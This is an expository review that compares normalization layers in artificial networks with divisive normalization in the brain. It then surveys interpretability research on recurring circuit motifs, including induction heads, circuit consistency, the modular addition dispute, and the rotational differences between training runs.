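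Among normalization layers, batch normalization least resembles the neural equation. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, which models how people listen to one voice among several, uses layer normalization because, like sensory normalization, it depends on the current stimulus, whereas batch normalization depends on the training data. The biological counterpart of batch normalization may instead be homeostasis, which Shen, Wang and Navlakha (2021) compare with artificial normalization in *A Correspondence between Normalization Strategies in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*. A neuron that adjusts itself to its own average activity does something similar to a unit in batch normalization. The comparison concerns their shared effect, stable activity, and does not require them to follow the same equation as V1.

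### Early tests of the neural version

Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, wrote batch, layer and divisive normalization as one formula with different pools. Their divisive version pools features within a small window of the image and, unlike the V1 model, also subtracts the local mean. They also gave the batch and layer versions a σ large enough to have an effect, to test how much of any advantage came from this constant.

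They tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs sorted into 10 and 100 categories. In some versions, they added a training penalty that favours sparse activity. Each table cell gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100. Without normalization, the same network scored 75.7% on CIFAR-10 and 44.1% on CIFAR-100.

| Pool | Standard form | With σ | With σ and the penalty |
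|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 78.1%, 48.1% | 80.2%, 50.1% | 81.8%, 51.6% |
| Layer | 72.1%, 42.5% | 80.8%, 48.6% | 80.9%, 49.6% |
| Local (divisive) | – | 80.6%, 48.9% | 81.2%, 50.7% |

Layer normalization made the network worse in its standard form but better once it included σ, the constant from the neural equation. With σ included, the choice of pool changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, so σ mattered more here than which units supplied the divisor. The penalty alone also helped, raising layer normalization to 79.9% on CIFAR-10. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of σ, because Ren and colleagues also removed the learned numbers g_j and b_j from their modified layer version.

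In a small language model, standard layer normalization again did slightly worse than no normalization, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word) of 119.2 against 115.7. The modified layer version reached 101.7 and the local divisive version 102.2. In a deeper image network, however, standard batch normalization was more accurate than the divisive version, scoring 92.6% against 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% against 66.6% on CIFAR-100, though Ren and colleagues had not tuned the divisive version as thoroughly. When they let that network learn σ for each layer, σ tended to shrink with depth and was close to zero in the last convolutional layer. A large σ may therefore help only in the early layers, which people most often compare with V1.

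In *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*, Miller, Chung and Miller added divisive normalization to AlexNet, the network that had used local response normalization. They arranged the features of each convolutional layer along a line and let each feature suppress others by an amount that fell exponentially with distance, using learned constants. This generally raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on both CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet photograph collection, whether the network used batch normalization, a related method called group normalization, or neither. Division followed by batch normalization performed best, so the two operations probably have different effects. Division also concentrated a layer's activity in fewer units, while the standard normalization layers spread it more evenly.

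These gains are modest and come from networks that engineers have since replaced. They show that V1-like division can help an artificial network recognize images, but not that standard normalization layers succeed because they resemble this division.

### Transformers without normalization layers

If pooled division were essential to the standard layers, replacing them with something that has no pool should do harm. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalization layer in a range of transformers with a function they call Dynamic Tanh:

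DyT(x) = tanh(αx)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and the network learns the number α. The idea came from plots of trained layer normalization's outputs against its inputs, which were often S-shaped.

The neural equation helps explain the curve. Suppose an RMS layer has 100 units, and 99 of the inputs have a mean square of 1. If the remaining unit's input is 1, 10 or 100, its output is 1, 7.1 or 9.95. The output levels off because the unit belongs to its own normalization pool, just as responses saturate in Heeger's model. Stronger activity in the other units would flatten the RMS layer's curve but would not affect Dynamic Tanh, which uses only the unit's own input.

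Dynamic Tanh is therefore a compressive nonlinearity, the kind of model that failed to account for masking in macaque V1. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that transformers using it perform as well as or better than those with normalization layers. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute its success to the limit it puts on extreme values, which keeps training stable. They searched many functions of this kind for a better one and arrived at Derf, which is based on the error function, another S-shaped curve. These networks seem to need the saturation that normalization layers provide, which a unit can produce alone, rather than the suppression of one unit by others.

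A second line of work removes the normalization layers after training. In 2025 Luca Baroni, Stefan Heimersheim and colleagues took GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and gradually replaced the standard deviation in each normalization layer with a fixed number while training the models a little further. Every size of GPT-2 still worked afterwards. In the largest, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, rose by 0.03, equivalent to a rise of about 3% in perplexity. Division that depends on the input evidently contributes little to the trained model's predictions, although it may have been important during training. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the effect on a much larger model could be different.

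One function of the division did disappear when normalization was removed. In 2024, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues had described neurons that regulate confidence in GPT-2 and other language models. Such a neuron adds activity in a direction that barely affects the scores of individual words but increases the divisor in the last normalization layer, which shrinks all the scores together. For example, if the neuron doubles the length of the activity vector from 10 to 20, a lead of 4 between two words' scores falls to 2. If those are the only two words, the leading word's probability after softmax drops from 98% to 88%. The added activity acts like a mask that evokes no response by itself, so the models had learned to use the built-in division for something like masking. Baroni and colleagues found these neurons inactive in the versions of GPT-2 without normalization.

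Both kinds of experiment kept softmax in the attention layers. A transformer without normalization layers still divides each exponential by a pooled sum at every attention step, so these results do not show that transformers can work without any pooled division.

### Normalizing activity or normalizing errors

If normalization layers matter mostly during training, a brain that normalizes its activity might not gain the same benefit. In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in artificial networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. The networks learned to classify small pictures of clothing, each with its brightness shifted by a random amount.

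Standard layer normalization improved the networks' accuracy, especially when the brightness varied more. Eyono and colleagues then removed it and trained two groups of inhibitory units to do the same job, one by subtraction and the other by division. These units learned to bring the mean and variance of excitatory activity close to the values that layer normalization produces, and did so better than inhibition by subtraction alone. But networks with both groups still classified the pictures less accurately than networks with standard layer normalization.

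The missing ingredient was in the error signals. During training, the learning algorithm calculates an error signal δ_i for each unit, which measures how a small increase in the unit's input would affect the network's total error, and uses it to adjust the unit's weights. Layer normalization changes this signal as well as the activity:

new δ_i = (δ_i − δ̄ − ẑ_i m) / √(v + ε)

Here δ̄ is the average error signal across the layer, ẑ_i is the unit's normalized activity, and m is the average of δ_i ẑ_i. The two subtractions remove weight changes that would have no effect on the output of layer normalization. Subtracting δ̄ removes changes that would add the same amount to every input, and subtracting ẑ_i m removes changes that would only scale the differences between the inputs.

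When Eyono and colleagues applied this formula to the error signals of the networks with inhibitory normalization, accuracy rose to the level of standard layer normalization. They then tested the three parts of the formula separately. Subtracting the average error was enough to match standard layer normalization, both with constant brightness and with the widest range of brightness. Networks that used only the division or only the second subtraction performed significantly worse.

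This result weakens the analogy with V1 because the useful effect was on learning signals, which the neural equation does not describe, and because the useful operation was subtraction. The task may have favoured subtraction, since a shift in brightness adds a constant to every pixel, whereas a change in contrast would multiply the differences between pixels. But subtracting the average also sufficed when the brightness did not vary, so this cannot be the whole explanation. It is unknown whether real neurons normalize their learning signals. Eyono and colleagues suggest looking at inhibition of the outer dendrites of cortical cells, where such signals may arrive.

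### Division that engineers build in

Designers built division into all the layers discussed so far. Experiments with such networks can show what division is good for, but not that learning would produce it.

The evidence for the usefulness of divisive normalization is mixed. Cirincione (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added it to a network whose first stage imitates V1. The new network kept 99% of the original's accuracy on clean images, and its accuracy on images with distortions such as noise or blur was 18% higher in relative terms. It was a better match than the original for the contrast responses and surround suppression of primate V1, but not for all of V1's other properties.

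Two studies from one laboratory compared division with subtraction more systematically, in model neurons with branching dendrites. In both studies, each branch receives excitation E and inhibition I. Without input from other branches, a branch computes E / (1 + E + I) in the dividing version, which is shunting inhibition, and E − I in the subtracting version. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (Safaai, Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports that subtraction classified clean images better for most ways of splitting a neuron's connections between excitation and inhibition. Deeper dividing neurons coped better with noisy pixels, but subtraction coped better when the brightness of the whole image was scaled up or down strongly. The brightness result is surprising because theorists claim insensitivity to scale as one of the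 main benefits of division.

*When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (Safaai, Richards and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which division should help. The divisor must reliably track the unwanted variation and act on the pathway that the variation disturbs. The benefit of removing that variation must also outweigh the weakening of the signal and the noise that the divisor adds. A pool that fluctuates for unrelated reasons can therefore make a neuron's response less informative. This adds a condition to the usual efficiency arguments, which tend to rely on the pool's estimate being accurate.

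In other networks, engineers choose the form of the division before training. *Bio-inspired learnable divisive normalization for ANNs* describes a layer that combines shunting inhibition with learned interactions between features. Units in a network with this layer developed orientation tuning that kept its shape as contrast changed, as it does in simple cells. In *Density Modeling of Images using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (2015), the weights and exponents of the division were fitted to the statistics of photographs. The fitted values did not resemble any of the earlier versions of divisive normalization that the general formula includes. As with the pool that Burg and colleagues learned from V1 recordings, the modellers chose to use division, and the data determined only the pattern of weights.

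### Division that training produces

If networks developed division without being designed to, that would be better evidence that division is a natural solution to a problem. Martos (2025), in *Divisive normalization underlying efficient inference in a deep generative model*, looked for it in variational autoencoders trained on natural images as models of V1. A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder estimates the values of hidden variables that could have produced an image, and the uncertainty of each estimate. The decoder reconstructs the image from those variables.

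A standard variational autoencoder showed only limited evidence of division. Martos then made one change to the decoder, so that one hidden variable multiplied the combined effect of the others. After training, this variable tracked image contrast, the other variables depended less on contrast, and the encoder showed several signs of divisive normalization. Unlike the standard model, the modified model also reproduced the fall in response variability that accompanies suppression in V1.

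The change works because multiplying in the decoder requires something like division in the encoder. The decoder now builds an image as

x ≈ s f(z)

where s is the scale and f(z) is the picture that the other variables z describe. If the contrast of an image doubles, the simplest explanation is that s has doubled and z has stayed the same. To recover z, the encoder has to cancel the effect of s. This is the Gaussian scale mixture from the theory of efficient coding, but here a network discovered the cancellation through training.

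Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, describe a model of this kind more fully. They trained it and a standard model under identical conditions and with the same total number of hidden variables, so the difference came from the role of the scale. For each image, they compared every hidden variable's estimate with the response of the corresponding linear filter and fitted a straight line. A shallower slope means the encoder reduced the filters' responses more. In the model with a scale, the slope fell as contrast and overall activity rose, as expected under division by a pool. In the standard model, it tended to rise with activity. They also fitted an explicit normalization equation to both encoders and found larger pool weights in the model with a scale.

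The division came with better uncertainty estimates. An encoder should be less certain about a faint or ambiguous image, but the standard model was often just as confident. Catoni and colleagues blended pairs of handwritten digits and measured the uncertainty as one digit changed into the other. In the model with a scale, uncertainty peaked in the middle for 44 of the 45 pairs, compared with 14 in the standard model. Two other methods for improving uncertainty estimates, which left the decoder unchanged, did not solve the problem.

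The network learned division with some prompting from its design. The modellers knew from image statistics that a shared scale was useful, and their decoder multiplies by such a scale. Training produced the inverse operation in the encoder. The evidence is also indirect. The tests used natural images rather than a preferred pattern with a silent mask, and a shallow slope shows that responses shrink but not which units cause this. The two studies also share an author and a method, so they are not independent discoveries.

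Other networks give partial support. In 2020 work cited by Catoni and colleagues, Rodrigo Echeveste and colleagues trained recurrent networks to represent uncertainty through fluctuations in their activity. The problem again included a shared scale, and the networks' average responses followed divisive normalization. The three-layer convolutional network that Burg and colleagues fitted to V1 also developed cross-orientation suppression without built-in division, but it was trained on the responses of real neurons and may have copied the suppression from them.

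Training may often not favor division, because a binary decision does not require it. *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* proves that the output E / (1 + E + I) exceeds a half exactly when E − I exceeds 1, and that every other output threshold is likewise equivalent to a threshold on a weighted difference of E and I. A single unit that only has to report whether its evidence passes a threshold can therefore do as well by subtracting as by dividing. The two operations differ when later stages need the graded value of the output, or when the results of several divisions are combined. For example, the decoder of a variational autoencoder needs graded values from the encoder to reconstruct the image.

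## Searching for recurring motifs in trained networks

The researchers who found division in trained autoencoders knew which operation they were looking for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, usually don't. They study a network's internal activity to work out which operations it has learned. If two networks seem to work alike, they then have to ask, much as physiologists did with normalization, whether the networks share a function, a computation or the wiring that carries it out.

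### Features, circuits and universality

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount the history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized what AlexNet had learned, and found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper layers detected increasingly complex patterns. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues built on such observations in a research programme called Circuits, which rested on three claims. The first was that networks contain features, which are patterns of activity that represent something recognizable, such as a curve or a wheel. The second was that connections between features form circuits, as when detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. The third, the universality hypothesis, was that separately trained networks learn similar features and circuits. Their evidence for universality was mostly anecdotal,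 such as curve detectors they had seen in several image networks.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. The strong form holds that all networks trained in a similar way learn the same features and circuits, while the weak form holds that they follow the same principles but may apply them through different features and circuits. In small networks trained on a family of mathematical operations, they found support for the weak form and evidence against the strong one. All the networks seemed to use one general algorithm but differed in which versions of it they learned.

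Carandini and Heeger's claim about normalization is closer to weak universality, since it allows different circuits to carry out the same computation. It therefore has the same weakness, which is that a looser definition of "the same principles" makes the claim harder to refute.

### What made normalization persuasive

The case for normalization has four strengths that a claim about a motif in artificial networks would also need:

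- A short equation states the operation, so an experiment can contradict it.
- The same constants predict several effects, as they did for saturation, masking and tuning in macaque V1.
- The equation fits systems as different as the fly's antennal lobe and monkey V1, not only areas that may inherit normalization from one another.
- Interventions tested the proposed mechanisms, as when blocking GABA receptors abolished masking in the fly but not in the cat.

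Several interpretability researchers have compared their work with biology. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) models his criteria for matching circuits on neurophysiology, where researchers group cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) compares trained networks with degeneracy, in which different biological structures do the same job, and with system drift, in which the wiring of a gene network changes over evolution while its function stays the same. Neither uses divisive normalization as the model. Treating it as a standard for interpretability is an inference from the two literatures, and neither field has adopted the four criteria above as a test.

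### Induction heads

The best-known candidate motif in language models is the induction head. A transformer's attention layers contain many attention heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head scores the earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's list of numbers. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight.

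Suppose that a text mentions "Mira Kovac" and that the name "Mira" appears again later. If each name is a single token, the model can predict "Kovac" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. It adds to "Kovac" a record that "Mira" came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Mira" gives high scores to tokens that carry such a record of "Mira". If "Kovac" scores 6 and 20 other tokens score 0, the weight on "Kovac" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95%.
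3. The induction head copies information about "Kovac" to the second "Mira", which raises the score of "Kovac" as the next token.

Induction heads apply the rule that if B followed A earlier in the text, B will probably follow A again. The rule works for random sequences as well as for names. Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021, and in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported finding it in transformers of many sizes.

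The rule for induction heads is as short as the normalization equation but less exact, because it predicts which token the head will favour but not by how much. Induction heads have no counterpart to σ, a constant that a researcher can measure in one experiment and use to predict the result of another.

However, the three-step account predicts more than one effect. If it is right, an induction head should use the output of a previous-token head, and the connection should be visible in the model's weights. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. They identified induction heads by their attention and then examined their weights. These heads had stronger links to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. This is a real test of the account because the heads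 were selected without using the weights, although the account predicts only the direction of the difference.

Trott examined how reliably the first step develops. He proposes that circuits in different models can correspond in five ways: their function, their position in the network, when they develop in training, their relations to other components, and the region of weight or activation space they occupy. He measured attention to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In nearly all the runs, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve over training time explained 95% of the variance in the score of each model's strongest head. The layers containing these heads varied considerably more.

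Larger models also reached higher peaks, but this may be partly because they have more heads to pick the strongest from. The 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads, while the 70-million-parameter model has 48. Trott also points out that a head needs the attention pattern to perform the function, but having the pattern does not show that it does. And since all these models share an architecture and training data, their agreement is more like finding normalization in several macaques than finding it in both macaques and flies.

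Intervention experiments provide good evidence for copying circuits, but the evidence that induction heads play a larger role is weaker. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models, and removing a circuit almost always reduced the model's accuracy to zero. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. Removing the heads greatly weakened this ability in small models, but most of the evidence from large models was correlational. Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how directly induction heads are involved.

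### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Most circuits have had less scrutiny than induction heads. Researchers usually test whether removing a circuit harms performance and whether the circuit can perform the task alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) adds two tests. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that most of the same parts appear for different examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

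They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models with roughly two to four billion parameters. For 1,000 examples of each task, they scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers) as the parts, and once with individual neurons. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but hundreds of thousands of neurons.

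The table gives results for two scoring methods, EAP-IG first and RelP second. The last column compares the accuracy a task lost without its own circuit with the average loss without another task's circuit.

| Parts | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 percentage points |
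| Individual neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but not consistent. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the one model they tested with them, circuits of these features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

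In a search for motifs, low specificity is not necessarily a failure, because a canonical computation should serve many tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop reusable operations. But a part can be necessary for many tasks without being a motif. Damage to the eye impairs every visual task, for example, but the eye is not a canonical computation. In one model, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, but 14 of them were whole MLP blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons and may do different things in different tasks. To identify a motif, a researcher would have to show that a shared part performs the same operation in each task.

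The choice of method can also create or hide a match. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both circuits. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 on average. If researchers analyze each model with a different method, the choice of methods could therefore affect the comparison more than the differences between the models.

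### A shared core that seems to shrink

The circuit can change with the input even when the method, model and task stay the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave each Pythia model five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model had to supply the target. There were five conditions, with words drawn from one of four ranges of frequency in the training data or from a mixture of all four. An algorithm removed connections between heads and MLP blocks whenever removing them barely changed the output. Three runs for each condition in each of five models produced 75 circuits.

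The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and more so in larger models. The connections found in all five conditions recovered less of the full circuit's accuracy in larger models, which weakens the case that they are the common mechanism.

| Model size (parameters) | Overlap between circuits from different conditions | Accuracy recovered by connections found in all five conditions |
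|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.76 | 71% |
| 160 million | 0.56 | 67% |
| 410 million | 0.43 | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.47 | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.37 | 14% |

Three results are strong evidence against the idea that larger models use separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Circuits found using different words from the same frequency range overlapped hardly more than circuits from different ranges (0.39 against 0.37 in the largest model). When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found in only one condition to the shared core, accuracy in the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as in the condition they came from. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuit.

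Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. If several routes through the network can do the same job, the algorithm may keep a different one each time. Suppose it keeps each useful connection with 90% probability, independently in each condition. Then 59% of these connections will appear in all five conditions and 99% in at least three. If a larger model has more alternative routes and the probability falls to 70%, these figures fall to 17% and 84%. The strict core can therefore shrink even if the mechanism stays the same.

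The method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table, depending on a cue. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts of the network. The circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

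The parts of the copying circuit were more stable than the exact connections between them. In the largest model, the core found in all conditions included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head, but it recovered only 14% of the accuracy. These comparisons are within single models, so they do not test universality. But they set a baseline for such tests, because circuits from two separately trained models could differ at least this much without using different mechanisms.

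### Agreement between separately trained models

Schiffman tried to avoid the problem of redundant connections by comparing patterns of activity. He looked for directions along which a layer's activity varies strongly across inputs and strongly affects the output. He calls a small set of such directions an algorithmic core if keeping only that set preserves performance and removing it brings performance close to chance.

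In the simplest case, Schiffman trained three small transformers on sequences of four possible symbols, where the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common, but in each network a core of three of the 64 dimensions of activity was enough for the task. The activity in the three cores matched almost perfectly after a change of coordinates. He also fitted a matrix that predicts the core's next state from its present one. Its eigenvalues, which describe how the state changes over time, closely matched those of the process that generated the sequences.

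The task explains much of this agreement. A network that solves it only needs to track the current symbol, and four points can differ along at most three dimensions. Any network that encodes the symbols in three dimensions would also give a matrix with nearly the same eigenvalues, because the sequence of symbols determines how the state changes. The result shows that the networks kept the same information, but it gives little evidence about how they used it.

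Results from large pretrained models are more informative. Schiffman studied how models choose between singular and plural verbs, using six models from four families with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction largely controlled the choice. When he reversed the activity along it, one model's probability of continuing "The key next to the cabinets" with "are" rose from 6% to 75%. Positions along this direction correlated between model families at 0.62 to 0.94. Some correlation is inevitable, since Schiffman chose each direction for its effect on verbs and all the models get most verbs right. But the correlations remained positive after he accounted for whether the nouns were singular or plural.

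Schiffman also tested a task with several steps. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". He found one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence, and fitted a matrix that predicts the second from the first. He then replaced the activity in the first core with activity from a sentence in which the other name was repeated. On average, the model's own matrix predicted 77% of the resulting change in the second core, and a matrix from another model, translated into the first model's coordinates, predicted 60%. Of these results, this is the closest to the fixed-parameter tests of normalization, because a relation measured in one system predicted how another would respond to an intervention.

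### The dispute over modular addition

Researchers have argued about universality most directly over modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: on a 12-hour clock, 7 plus 8 is 3. Small networks trained on this task tend to represent each number a as an angle θ_a on a circle. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that networks could combine these angles in two different ways, depending on their architecture. In the "Clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles and represents the result as the point

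(cos(θ_a + θ_b), sin(θ_a + θ_b))

In the "Pizza" algorithm, it adds the two points on the circle:

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b) = 2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

The Clock's result always lies 1 from the centre, while the Pizza's result moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the Pizza's result for 2 and 4 is 1.73 from the centre, but 0 and 6 cancel. Real networks use several circles with different spacings, so another circle can supply the answer when two numbers cancel on one. If networks trained on the same data really learned different algorithms, that would be a counterexample to universality.

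Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm. In hundreds of trained networks, they grouped the neurons that worked with the same circle and analysed each group as a whole. In the first layer of neurons after attention, both kinds of network showed the Pizza pattern, in which activity filled a disc and weakened as the two numbers moved apart. The same was true of a network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published as an example of the Clock.

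Another architecture receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations. Its activity formed a torus, the surface of a ring, and needed four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same class of solution because adding pairs of the torus's coordinates produces the disc.

Their analysis seriously weakens the counterexample. But if a torus and a disc count as the same solution, universality becomes easier to satisfy, just as Kouh and Poggio's general formula made it easier for brain areas to share a canonical operation. Schiffman's results for the task also favour only weak universality, because his three networks all learned to add by rotation but used different sets of rotations.

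The comparison also depends on when training stops. With a standard penalty on large weights, Schiffman's cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as training continued. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, so the networks were adding redundant copies of their existing solution.

### Shared causes of agreement

Networks may also share a motif for reasons that have little to do with its usefulness. Transformers, for example, contain division mostly because their designers built it in. The induction circuit also depends on the architecture, since it uses attention heads in at least two successive layers. Training data can have a similar effect. Schiffman's six language models differ in size, training text and how they split text into tokens, but all are transformers trained on large amounts of human writing, much of it in English.

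Comparing training runs rules out chance differences in the starting weights as the explanation, but not these shared causes. To test those, researchers would need to vary the architecture while keeping the data fixed, then vary the data while keeping the architecture fixed. The modular addition studies varied the architecture by comparing transformers with simpler networks. For induction heads, the equivalent of the fly would be a network without attention that learned, from other kinds of data, to match a past event and retrieve what followed it.

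A shared task can also lead networks to develop the same motif, but it is a different kind of shared cause. In the efficient coding account, normalization recurs because natural inputs have similar statistics, and proponents count this in its favour. Agreement that comes from the task is informative if the networks could have solved the task in other ways. Schiffman's four-symbol task allows almost no other solutions, so agreement between networks trained on it is weak evidence.

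### Different wiring behind the same computation

Two networks that perform the same computation may be wired differently, as neuroscientists knew from small circuits as well as from normalization. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated millions of versions of a circuit that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and found that versions with very different connection strengths could produce almost the same rhythm. Trott cites this work as evidence that biological networks use a variety of mechanisms.

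In artificial networks, the difference may come partly from the coordinates each network uses. Suppose one network signals a feature by activity in the direction (1, 0), and another signals the same feature in the direction (0, 1). A detector built for the first network takes the dot product of the two directions, 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so it doesn't detect the feature in the second. Rotating the second network's activity 90° clockwise makes the detector work.

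McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports this on a larger scale in nine training runs of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one run and used it to reconstruct the activity of another. The reconstruction was worse than guessing the average activity. After he applied a single rotation, estimated from a sample of both runs' activity, it was almost as good as in the original run.

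Yet by the standard measure, which compares the directions of features, 98% of the features in the two runs matched. This is hard to reconcile with McCann's conclusion that the rotations are effectively random, because randomly rotated features in a 512-dimensional space should have a best-match similarity of about 0.2, and he reports averages above 0.9. Until others replicate his results, they support the claim that the standard measure can mislead more strongly than the claim that networks differ only by a rotation.

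The difference matters to anyone who wants to change what a model does, because an intervention that works in one model can fail or backfire in another, even if both perform the same computation. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to strengthen some property of its output. McCann found that without the rotation, steering vectors from one Pythia run had the opposite effect in another.
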